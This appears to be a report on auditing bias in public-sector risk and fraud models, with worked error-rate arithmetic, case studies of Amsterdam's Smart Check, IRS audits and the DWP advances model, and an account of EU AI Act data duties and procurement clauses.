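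Unequal treatment continued after the pilot ended, because the city went back to caseworkers whose errors were also uneven. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. That is a strong objection to rejecting a model solely because it has some bias, but a weaker one to the position of the Participation Council, which had long considered the existing process discriminatory and did not want the city to automate it.

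Extra safeguards may not persuade the people affected to accept AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of research on benefit recipients, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it.

### Why a model cannot be fair by every measure

Even a longer pilot could not have made Smart Check equal on every measure if the groups differed in how often their applications needed investigating. The housing agency from earlier sections would have the same problem with a tool that had identical error rates for two groups of 1,000 claimants.

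| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overpaid | 100 | 300 |
| Overpaid, flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Overpaid, not flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Correctly paid, flagged | 90 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 77% |

The last row shows the tool's predictive value. About three-quarters of its flags are right in group B but fewer than half in group A, because group A has fewer overpaid people and more correctly paid people who could be flagged by mistake. To raise group A's predictive value to 77% without missing more overpayments, the tool would have to cut that group's wrong flags from 90 to about 23. Group A's false positive rate would then be 2.6%, while group B's would still be 10%.

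The general relation is:

false positive rate = (1 − false negative rate) × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

Here p is the share of the group that the agency overpaid and v is the predictive value. If two groups have different values of p but the same v and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

Amsterdam's first model shows the conflict in real data. Lighthouse's figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the test needed investigating. The model had a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants, but its flags on them were more often correct. Someone who looked only at predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, would have concluded that the model was harder on Dutch applicants.

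A model with better information can make fewer errors in both groups and narrow several gaps at once, even though the formula rules out equality on all three measures. Lighthouse therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The formula also uses the labels as recorded. If investigators had wrongly labelled some non-Dutch applicants, the real difference between the groups could have been smaller than 47% against 60%, and so could the conflict between the measures.

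An agency therefore has to choose which error rate to equalise across groups. The false positive rate matters more if a flag leads to an investigation, and the false negative rate matters more if a flag brings extra help.

### Is bias a problem of the data?

The best evidence that the data is to blame comes from experiments that change only the data. When Amsterdam reweighted its training cases but kept the same type of model and the same 15 variables, a gap of almost two to one nearly disappeared on the old applications. Rolf and colleagues shifted errors between groups by changing only the mix of skin photographs, and Obermeyer and colleagues altered which patients ranked highest by changing only the label. Buyers can also look for faults in the data and ask suppliers to fix them.

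Other experiments change something other than the data. In the UK police test, the same algorithm searched the same faces at different thresholds. The gap in false matches between Black and White women was about 1 percentage point at one threshold and 57 at another. If a model is too simple to represent a group's pattern, more records of the same kind will not help either.

The choice of target is harder to classify as a data problem or a design problem. The hospital's cost records were accurate, but cost was a poor guide to who needed care. This could be called a bad label, which is a problem with the data, or a bad objective, which is a problem with the design. People who hold either view would recommend the same change, but they might blame different people, since a supplier may have prepared the data and the agency may have chosen the target.

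Amnesty International makes the strongest case against treating bias as a data problem, arguing that even "flawless" data would produce discrimination if the system's objective subjects marginalised people to more scrutiny than others. Its use of "bias" covers more than differences in error rates. A welfare fraud model could have equally low error rates for men and women, or for Dutch people and migrants, and still scrutinise only people poor enough to need welfare. Amnesty International also objects to investigating people because they resemble past offenders rather than because of something they did, and no improvement in the data would answer that objection.

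Amnesty International concludes that governments should ban risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. Its claim that data can never be free of bias is convincing, but does not by itself support a ban, because caseworkers' judgements are not free of bias either. The case for a ban depends more on whether governments should ever be allowed to suspect people on the basis of statistics, and on whether profiling works well enough to justify the harm. *Automating Suspicion* says there is remarkably little published evidence that it does. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, also says there is limited evidence on how such systems behave in real organisations.

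Weerts also rejects the idea that discrimination is a purely technical problem. The risk depends partly on what happens to the people a system selects, whether staff review the result and whether people can get mistakes corrected in time. For example, De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam instead use an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It could use some of the same records as Smart Check and make just as many mistakes, but a person it wrongly selected might receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

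## How is a data audit done on a system bought from a supplier?

Amsterdam could examine Smart Check's training cases because the city had investigated and labelled them itself. An agency that buys a finished tool has only the tool, its own records and whatever the supplier agrees to hand over. It can count the tool's errors on its own cases with little help, but it needs the supplier's help to find out where the training data came from and what is wrong with them.

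The table sets out an audit of the housing agency's ranking tool, in the order in which the agency would do it.

| Step | What the supplier has to provide | What the agency can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose and the affected population | The tool's intended use and known limits | Define the decision, the people it affects and the worst errors |
| Trace provenance | Who collected the training claims, when, where and why | Trace its own live data back to the source |
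| Compare coverage with a benchmark | Counts of training claims by group, region and year | Get matching counts from the caseload or census |
| Measure missing fields by group | Share of blanks in each field for each group, and the method of filling them | Measure blanks in its own claims |
| Check the labels | Labelling rules and a random sample of labelled claims | Review a random sample of local claims |
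| Measure errors by group | Access to the tool, its scores and its threshold | Run the tool on private test claims |
| Repeat after retraining | Notice of each new version, and access to the old one | Run both versions on the same claims |

### From the purpose to the error rates

The right benchmark depends on the system's purpose. The housing tool ranks existing claims, so the affected population is the caseload of 100,000 households. If the agency wanted to find tenants who qualify for support but have never applied, it would need the census instead, because the caseload leaves them out. The agency should also choose the groups, the error rates and the largest acceptable gap at this stage, before the results can influence the choice.

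The agency traces provenance by asking who collected the claims in the training data, when, and whether caseworkers chose them at random or after tip-offs. A supplier that bought its records from another firm may not know. The agency should then record the answer as "unknown" and rely more on its own tests. The agency's live data need the same scrutiny, because an income field from the tax authority may hold an annual total, as it did in Robodebt. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) advised governments to secure the access they need to the data a supplier's system uses and produces.

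A coverage check needs only counts. Suppose seasonal workers make up 8% of the caseload but only 1% of the training claims (400 of 40,000). That is one-eighth of the number a proportional sample would contain. If 10% of those 400 claims were overpaid, the tool had 40 examples of overpaid seasonal workers' claims to learn from. The supplier can provide these counts without revealing anyone's record, so confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse.

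An overall figure for missing fields can hide a large gap between groups. If hours worked is blank for 28% of seasonal workers and 3% of other claimants, the field can still be 95% complete overall. *Statement 16* of the Australian Government's technical standard recommends profiling the data, which includes looking for invalid entries and duplicates and cross-tabulating fields. The Australian Government also lists a completeness check that all required fields are filled. A default value of zero would pass that check, so the agency should also look for suspiciously common values.

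Staff check the labels by judging a random sample of claims again without seeing the original outcome. *Statement 16* suggests that experts spot-check the result. If reviewers overturn 4% of the "overpaid" labels for salaried claimants but 30% of those for seasonal workers, the model has learned a much less reliable pattern for seasonal workers. If privacy law prevents the supplier from sharing another agency's claims, an independent auditor could review them on the supplier's premises, under the buyer's rules.

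The agency can measure errors by group without the training data, but it needs the tool's scores because a list of flagged claims shows the errors at only one threshold. The earlier checks then help show whether a gap in error rates between groups comes from too few training claims or from wrong labels.

After the supplier retrains the tool, the agency runs the old and new versions on the same claims, so any difference in the results must come from the tool. It should leave out any claims it has since given the supplier for training, and add recent ones. A change to a threshold, benefit rule or data source is also a reason to repeat the test.

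### How many people the test needs

An error rate from a test is an estimate. For a rate r measured on n people chosen at random, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

Suppose the tool wrongly flags 10 of 100 correctly paid tenants under 21. The false positive rate is 10% and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 16%. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the audit would need about 865 such tenants.

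| Correctly paid people from the group in the test | 95% margin for a rate of 10% |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points |
| 865 | 2.0 points |
| 3,458 | 1.0 point |

Tenants under 21 head 2% of households. If the agency pays 90% of them correctly, it would have to review about 48,000 claims chosen at random from the whole caseload to find 865 correctly paid young tenants, but only about 960 if it sampled young tenants directly.

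False negative rates are harder to measure because they depend on overpaid claims, which are rarer. For a false negative rate of 20%, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,540 overpaid claims. Even if staff reviewed all 2,000 young tenants in the caseload and found 10% overpaid, the margin would be about 5.5 points. The agency has to accept that margin or combine several years of claims.

The gap between two groups' rates is less certain than either rate. Its margin of error is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so with 865 people in each group and rates near 10%, it is 2.8 points. In the first section's test of 1,200 claims, the false positive rate was 15 points higher for disabled claimants, with a margin of about 7 points, which is clear evidence of a difference. The false negative rate was 20 points higher, but chance could explain that gap because the test included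 only 20 overpaid disabled claimants, which made the margin about 23 points.

Such a result does not show that the tool treats both groups equally. If the largest acceptable gap is 5 points and the test finds a gap of 3 points with a margin of error of 2.8, the true gap could be 5.8 points. A strict acceptance test would require the upper end of the range to fall below the limit, which gives the supplier a reason to support a larger test. Even if the test finds no errors, the true error rate could, by a common rule of thumb, be as high as 3 divided by the number of people tested, or 3% for a test of 100 people.

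### When the agency does not record race or disability

Many agencies don't record race, religion or disability. To count errors by group, they can ask people which groups they belong to, link their records to another source or infer membership statistically. The law may limit all three methods, although the EU AI Act permits some processing of sensitive data to detect bias. The agency can avoid sharing this information with the supplier by sending the tool its usual inputs and matching the scores to the groups afterwards.

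Surveys give the most direct answer, but the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the tool wrongly flags 10% of each group. Everyone has an 80% chance of answering the equality questions, except the flagged members of B, who have a 50% chance. Among those who answer, the tool appears to have wrongly flagged 10% of A but only 6.5% of B. The overall response rate is still 78.5%, which doesn't reveal the problem. To detect it, the agency has to compare response rates for flagged and unflagged people in each group, and follow up with a sample of those who did not reply.

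An agency can avoid a new survey by linking its records to existing data. A health service or census office may hold self-reported race for some of the same people, and a trusted body can match the records and give the agency only the totals. Matching tends to fail for people who have moved or changed their names, and these people may be more common in some groups than in others.

In the United States, the best-known method of inferring which group a person belongs to is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surnames and addresses with census data. Suppose 40% of people with a claimant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. Suppose also that the claimant's neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 members of B nationally and 0.5 in every 10,000 members of A. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for B and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for A. The chance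 that the claimant belongs to B is therefore 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

Such a probability is too uncertain for a decision about one person, and it can also distort totals. Suppose 1,000 correctly paid claimants in the north of a city each have an 80% chance of belonging to B, and 1,000 in the south each have a 20% chance. The tool wrongly flags 20% of B and 10% of A, so it flags 180 people in the north and 120 in the south. If the agency counts each person as partly A and partly B according to these probabilities, it calculates that the tool wrongly flags 16.8% of B and 13.2% of A. This is a gap of 3.6 percentage points, while the real gap is 10.

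The agency could instead plot the flag rate against the probability of belonging to B, fit a straight line, and extend it to 0% and 100%. This gives the right answer if flags depend only on group. If the tool also flags an extra 3% of everyone in the north, the line exaggerates the gap between the groups.

| What affects the flags | Gap when weighting by probability | Real gap | Gap from the straight line |
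|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group only | 3.6 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Group, and living in the north | 5.4 points | 11.8 points | 15 points |

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) confirms that errors in BISG predictions of race often correlate with the outcome, which generally makes racial gaps look smaller than they are. The paper's correction uses surnames to separate the effect of race from that of other factors. On North Carolina voter records, it cut the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. Because that figure is the best result, an agency should check any such method on local people whose race it knows.

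### Race and US tax audits

The best-documented use of these methods is on a system that was not purchased, the US Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) own selection of tax returns for audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 tax audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so they estimated it from first name, surname and census block group, a small neighbourhood.

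Elzayn and colleagues calculated a range for the gap. The weighted estimate gives the lower end and the straight line gives the upper end, as in the second row of the table above. The real gap lies between them if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same predicted probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers at least as often as others. Second, among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher predicted probability at least as often as those with a lower one. To check these conditions, they linked some of the returns to self-reported race from other government records. They validated the race predictions on North Carolina voter registrations, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*.

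The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall rate was 0.54%. This gap could reflect differences in unpaid tax, so Elzayn and colleagues needed to know how much tax people actually owed, including people whom the IRS would not normally have chosen to audit.

Researchers had nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, in which IRS staff check returns almost line by line. They used these audits as a trusted measure of underreported tax among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

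Much of the gap in audit rates arose because the IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants targets excessive credit claims rather than all unpaid tax. In simulations, a model with the IRS's target selected Black claimants for audit more often than others, while one that targeted all underreported tax selected them less often. The claimants who underreported the most tax tended to have business income and were disproportionately non-Black. Switching to the broader target would have found more unpaid tax, but each audit would have cost more.

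As with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, a test of error rates alone would not have revealed this. Elzayn and colleagues, whose team included IRS and Treasury employees, also had unusual access to the training data for these audits. A public buyer would need a contract that gives its auditors similar access, or a supplier willing to retrain the model with different targets and share the results.

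### Universal Credit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also runs the system it audited, and lists no third-party involvement. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance on their first payment. A model scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. DWP asks claimants optional equality questions, but analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people gave a usable answer, both overall and among those the model referred. Too few referred claimants gave usable answers, so DWP tested only one protected characteristic, age, which it knew from dates of birth. It also compared people by nationality, reported illness and whether they claimed as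 a couple, but warned that these could not stand in for any protected characteristic.

A figure of 1 in the table means the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Rate of referral | Share of referrals that staff upheld |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
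| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

DWP advises caution about the oldest group, which made up only 0.1% of the requests it analysed. The small sample makes the figure of 49 imprecise but is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, which DWP found to be statistically significant. People of that age can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner. The model may have had too few similar claims to learn from.

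DWP counts a result as good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This test is weak because couples pass it even though staff upheld referrals of couples only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people. DWP published no false positive or false negative rates by group, but the table can be used to work out a minimum for one comparison. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of those referrals were wrong. The share of requests wrongly referred must therefore have been more than 2.8 times as high for the older group. For non-UK nationals, it was about 2.3 times as high as for UK nationals, or somewhat more.

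These calculations treat a refusal by staff as proof of fraud, as DWP does. But staff could be stricter with some groups, or refuse an honest person who lacks documents. DWP reduces the risk that the model influences staff by not telling them a request's score or that the model referred it. It also sends them a random sample of low-risk requests, which it could use to estimate how much fraud the model misses in each group. However, in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official wrote that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances (Schofield, 2025).

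DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model in use, but promised to retrain it. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion so confidently, because DWP had not measured race, sex or disability. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, April 2026) reported that the model was still in use and quoted Amnesty International's warning that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That warning is slightly overstated, because DWP could survey a random sample of applicants and follow up with those who don't answer. The 70% rule prevents misleading tables, but gives DWP no reason to collect better data.

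Outsiders cannot easily check the data themselves. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a transparency record for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but withheld its answer on data completeness and representativeness under an exemption in freedom of information law. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined the model using classified information. Its report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), accepts that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, because other fields in a claim can differ by nationality.

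In October 2026, an MP asked how often AI referred claims for investigation, and asked for the rates by protected characteristic. DWP's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), said that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to select existing claims for review.

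### General-purpose language models

The housing agency has to test the summaries that the language model writes of claimants' letters, because it can rarely inspect the model's training text. Even with a full list of sources, the agency would know little about how the model handles a letter from a seasonal worker with limited English.

The agency can use matched pairs to compare how well the model summarises letters in fluent and broken English. In an invented example, staff take 400 fluent letters and list the facts that each summary must include. They rewrite each letter in broken English without changing the facts, and the model summarises both versions. It does worse on the rewritten letters.

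| | Rewritten letter: summary complete | Rewritten letter: summary omits a fact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fluent letter: summary complete | 330 | 30 |
| Fluent letter: summary omits a fact | 10 | 30 |

The model omits a fact from 40 of the fluent letters (10%) and 60 of the rewritten ones (15%). The margin of error for this 5-point gap is about 3 points. Some letters are harder to summarise than others, and comparing each letter with its own rewritten version removes that source of variation. If the agency had used two unrelated sets of 400 letters, the margin would have been about 4.6 points.

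Rewritten letters isolate the effect of language, but people with limited English may also write about different problems or send handwritten pages, so the agency should test real letters too. A language model can summarise the same letter differently each time. Repeating the test shows how much the summaries vary, but five runs on 400 letters provide less evidence than one run on 2,000 different letters. If the agency uses another model to mark the summaries, staff need to check a sample of the marks for each group, because the marking model may have the same weakness as the model that wrote the summaries.

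These tests are better than an inspection of the training text for finding out whether summaries are worse for one group. The agency still needs provenance checks, because the tests do not show where the supplier got its text or whether it had the right to use it. The tests also do not show why the model makes errors. The agency should keep its test letters private, like its test claims.

Test results apply only to the task and people tested. A model that summarises letters well may still give poor advice about eligibility, and a test on English letters does not show how well the model handles letters in Somali. The agency should also ask the supplier for a fixed version of the model and notice of any change.

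### Datasheets and technical standards

Agencies can base their questions for suppliers on published templates. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document in which its creators answer standard questions. They explain why they made the dataset, what each record represents, what is missing, how they collected and labelled the data, and which uses to avoid. They also state whether the data are a sample and, if so, of what population. A supplier FactSheet is a similar document for a finished AI service.

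A datasheet covers much of the provenance step, but the people who write it have an interest in making the data look good. A claim such as "The data are broadly representative" is of little use without counts that the agency can compare with its own caseload. Datasheets also describe the data before training, so they cannot replace a test of the tool's errors.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards deals with data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its parts cover terms, quality measures, management requirements, the process for maintaining quality and oversight by an organisation's leaders. The measures include ones for completeness, accuracy and representativeness. The series does not set one pass mark for every use, so a supplier's statement that it follows the series does not show that its data suit a particular agency. The agency should ask the supplier which measures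 it used, what the results were for each group and which population it used as the benchmark.

In May 2025 the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for buyers of AI, according to mystandards.biz's *IEEE Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems* (2025). IEEE argues in *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* that traditional government procurement is no longer suitable for technology with such large social effects. ICTlogy's *IEEE Approved Draft Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the standard's steps as defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating suppliers and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. IEEE says its training course on the standard will teach buyers to assess whether a product is fit for purpose and "built with quality inputs".

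In the tender, the housing agency could ask bidders for a datasheet that includes ISO/IEC 5259 measures broken down by group, and it could use the IEEE process to decide who checks the answers and when. It would still have to decide for itself how large a gap in errors between groups to accept.

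## What must suppliers to European public bodies show about their data?

Datasheets are voluntary, but the EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to meet standards for their data and document how they have done so. These duties start in December 2027 for systems that help to decide on benefits or assist the police, though many systems already in use will have until August 2030. Until the duties apply, what a European agency can find out about a supplier's data depends mainly on the contract.

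### Which public uses are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers only certain uses within each of its areas. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

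The housing agency's ranking tool would probably be high-risk because it helps decide who must repay a public benefit. Software that an EU police force used to search for suspects' faces in stored photographs would probably be high-risk too.

Some important public decisions fall outside the category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences. It acknowledges that bias in such tools can keep some groups from using public services.

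A provider can also conclude that a system in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk. It must then document its reasoning before the sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. A supplier might reach this conclusion about a tool that summarises claimants' letters. The agency should ask to see the reasoning while bidders are still competing.

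### The data duties in Article 10

Article 10 covers training data, validation data (which developers use to adjust a model before the final test) and test data. The European Commission's text lists eight matters that a provider's data management must address. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the provider must address | Example for the housing tool |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Why the tool learns from claims that caseworkers chose to review |
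| How and where the data originated, and the original purpose of any personal data | Which agencies reviewed the claims, and whether they did so to recover money |
| Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating | How caseworkers defined "overpaid", and how the supplier filled blanks |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Whether "overpaid" includes the agency's own mistakes |
| Whether enough suitable data are available | Whether 400 claims from seasonal workers are enough |
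| Possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination | Whether errors differ by group, and whether flagged claims become next year's training data |
| Measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | Collecting more claims or correcting labels |
| Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | No claims from farming regions |

Article 10 also sets a standard for the data themselves, because a supplier could do everything on this list and still have poor data. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" for it and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and gaps.

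Data must be "sufficiently" representative for the task, but free of errors only "to the best extent possible", which depends on what the supplier can achieve. Suppose 12% of the incomes in the training claims are wrong. If the payslips no longer exist, the supplier can argue that it has done all it could. If the payslips are in an archive that nobody has checked, that argument is much weaker. On a plain reading, the supplier cannot use the same argument to excuse unrepresentative data. If 400 claims from seasonal workers are too few for the tool's purpose, it does not matter that the supplier could not find more. Article 10 sets no minimum number of claims and does not say how much a supplier must spend on correcting errors.

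Where relevant, the data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. They must also reflect the place and conditions of use, as far as the purpose requires. A supplier can combine datasets to meet these standards, for example by adding claims from a rural agency to those from the capital.

Article 10 requires providers to take "appropriate measures" against biases they find, but it does not limit the difference in error rates between groups. This leaves room for disagreement about how large a difference is acceptable, so an agency that wants a firm limit has to put one in the contract.

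A high-risk system that does not learn from data must meet these standards only for its test data. This would offer limited protection against a scheme like Robodebt, which failed because of its rules and the records it processed. Some rule-based systems may not be covered at all, because the Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

Providers of most Annex III systems will assess their own compliance. Within Annex III, assessment by outside bodies currently applies only to biometric systems, according to the Omnibus. Providers must prepare technical documentation that lets national authorities check compliance, and smaller companies may use a simplified form. The public body receives instructions for use, which may contain much less information about the data.

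### The public body's own data

The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An annual income figure would arguably not be relevant if the system needed a person's earnings for a particular fortnight.

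Article 26's wording suits a dataset better than a single live record. One household's claim can't be representative of a population, but a wrong income in that claim can still trigger an investigation. The article does not require input data to be error-free or complete. EU data protection law fills part of this gap by requiring organisations to keep personal data accurate.

Public bodies must also check that a high-risk system is in the EU database and may not use it if it isn't. If they have reason to believe that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the national regulator.

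### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

The duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
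| Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The last row matters most to public buyers. If the housing agency signed a three-year contract in December 2026 and the tool's design did not change significantly, the contract would end in December 2029 without the supplier having to comply with Article 10.

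Later buyers may have to wait too. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the extra time applies to every unit of a type and model if at least one was lawfully on the market or in use before the relevant date. If the supplier sells its first copy in November 2027, an agency that buys an identical copy in 2029 may have no protection from Article 10 until August 2030. A significant design change would make the duties apply sooner, but the supplier and the agency may disagree about whether retraining the tool on new claims counts as one.

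The delay gives suppliers time to collect better data, but it also leaves agencies buying AI without these legal protections for several more years, unless they put similar duties in their contracts.

### When organisations may use sensitive data to find bias

EU law strictly limits the use of sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity and religion, so an agency cannot freely use disability records to compare error rates. Age and sex are not in this category, so comparing errors between younger and older tenants is easier.

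The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. Unlike the data duties, Article 4a already applies, partly so that suppliers can prepare for those duties.

The organisation must show that using the data is strictly necessary. It must explain in its records why other data, including artificially generated or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict reuse of the data, control and document who has access, and apply safeguards such as replacing names with codes. It may not share the data with other parties, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

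Under these conditions, an agency auditing a purchased system cannot simply send the supplier a list of disabled claimants, so it has to match the tool's scores to the groups itself. The ban on sharing may also make it hard to use ethnicity records held by a health service. If the agency deletes the data after correcting one version of the tool, it may have to collect them again to test the next.

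Article 4a does not oblige a deployer to look for bias, so an agency that has never asked claimants about disability does not have to start.

### The unfinished standards

Because Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, suppliers are waiting for European standards on how to comply. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

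Of the two most relevant standards, one covers dataset quality and the other covers bias. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, lists a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026. In August 2026, DIN listed no public draft of the dataset standard, which will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Article 10 leaves these properties vague.

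Standards for other parts of the Act are further along. The standard for quality management systems is already available, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg website. DIN scheduled the public consultation on the draft risk management standard to run from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

Davenport (2025), who leads the European working group writing both data standards, outlined early drafts of them in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The dataset standard covered the whole life of a dataset, from planning and labelling to maintenance and retirement, as well as keeping test data independent. In the outline of the bias standard, the part on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed".

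The group was not writing a standard for the use of sensitive data. Davenport explained that the law allows this use under certain conditions but doesn't require it, and that the committee lacked the relevant expertise. It was also unclear how a standard could define "strictly necessary". Each agency therefore has to interpret the phrase with its own lawyers.

The planned scope of the bias standard includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". If the final text relies heavily on that specification, a group that neither mentions could go unexamined. A buyer should therefore name the groups it is concerned about.

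To save time, the European standards bodies decided they could skip the usual formal vote on an AI standard if its public consultation was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version. A weakness that a reviewer points out could therefore remain in the first published version.

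A civil society organisation has also complained about the limited information that standards bodies must disclose, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The Ombudsman later wrote that the Commission's reply of February 2026 had clarified several aspects of its oversight.

### What the model clauses require

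Agencies can use contracts to get similar protections before the Act requires them. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provide terms that a public body can attach to a wider agreement. The clauses are optional, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not represent its official position.

Article 3 of the clauses turns Article 10 of the Act into promises from the supplier to the buyer. It repeats the eight matters in the table and the two qualifiers almost word for word. It also requires the supplier to consider foreseeable misuse, and it covers any data that could affect the system later in the contract, such as new claims used for retraining. But it doesn't apply to systems that learn nothing from data, so a buyer of a rule-based system needs separate terms on test data.

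The supplier must provide technical documentation that describes where the training data came from, how the supplier selected, labelled and cleaned them, and how accurate the system is for specific groups. This gives the buyer much of the information that the Act requires suppliers to make available to regulators. However, the buyer receives it on delivery, after choosing the product, so an agency that wants to compare bidders' data needs to request this information in the tender.

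Under the clauses, the agency owns the data it provides and any data the supplier creates or collects under the contract, including cleaned and labelled versions. The supplier may use these data only to perform the contract, unless the parties agree otherwise in Annex B. It must destroy them if the agency asks, though destroying the data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

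The supplier keeps its rights to its own data, but the agency can use the data as far as the contract requires. The supplier must hand the data over on request unless Annex B says otherwise. Many suppliers will probably want to change this default. The housing tool's supplier, for example, may have no right to share another agency's claims. Annex B is an empty table, which the housing agency might complete as follows.

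| Dataset | Permitted use | At the end of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's claims | The supplier may tune and test this agency's tool | The supplier destroys its copy |
| Labels that the supplier adds to those claims | Same as above | The supplier hands them over, then destroys its copy |
| The supplier's 40,000 training claims | An independent auditor may inspect them on the supplier's premises | No handover |

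The agency can audit the supplier once a year, and again after a substantial modification. The supplier must answer questions, make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. The agency can appoint an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. The agency pays the auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. The supplier must correct any defects within a reasonable period set by the agency.

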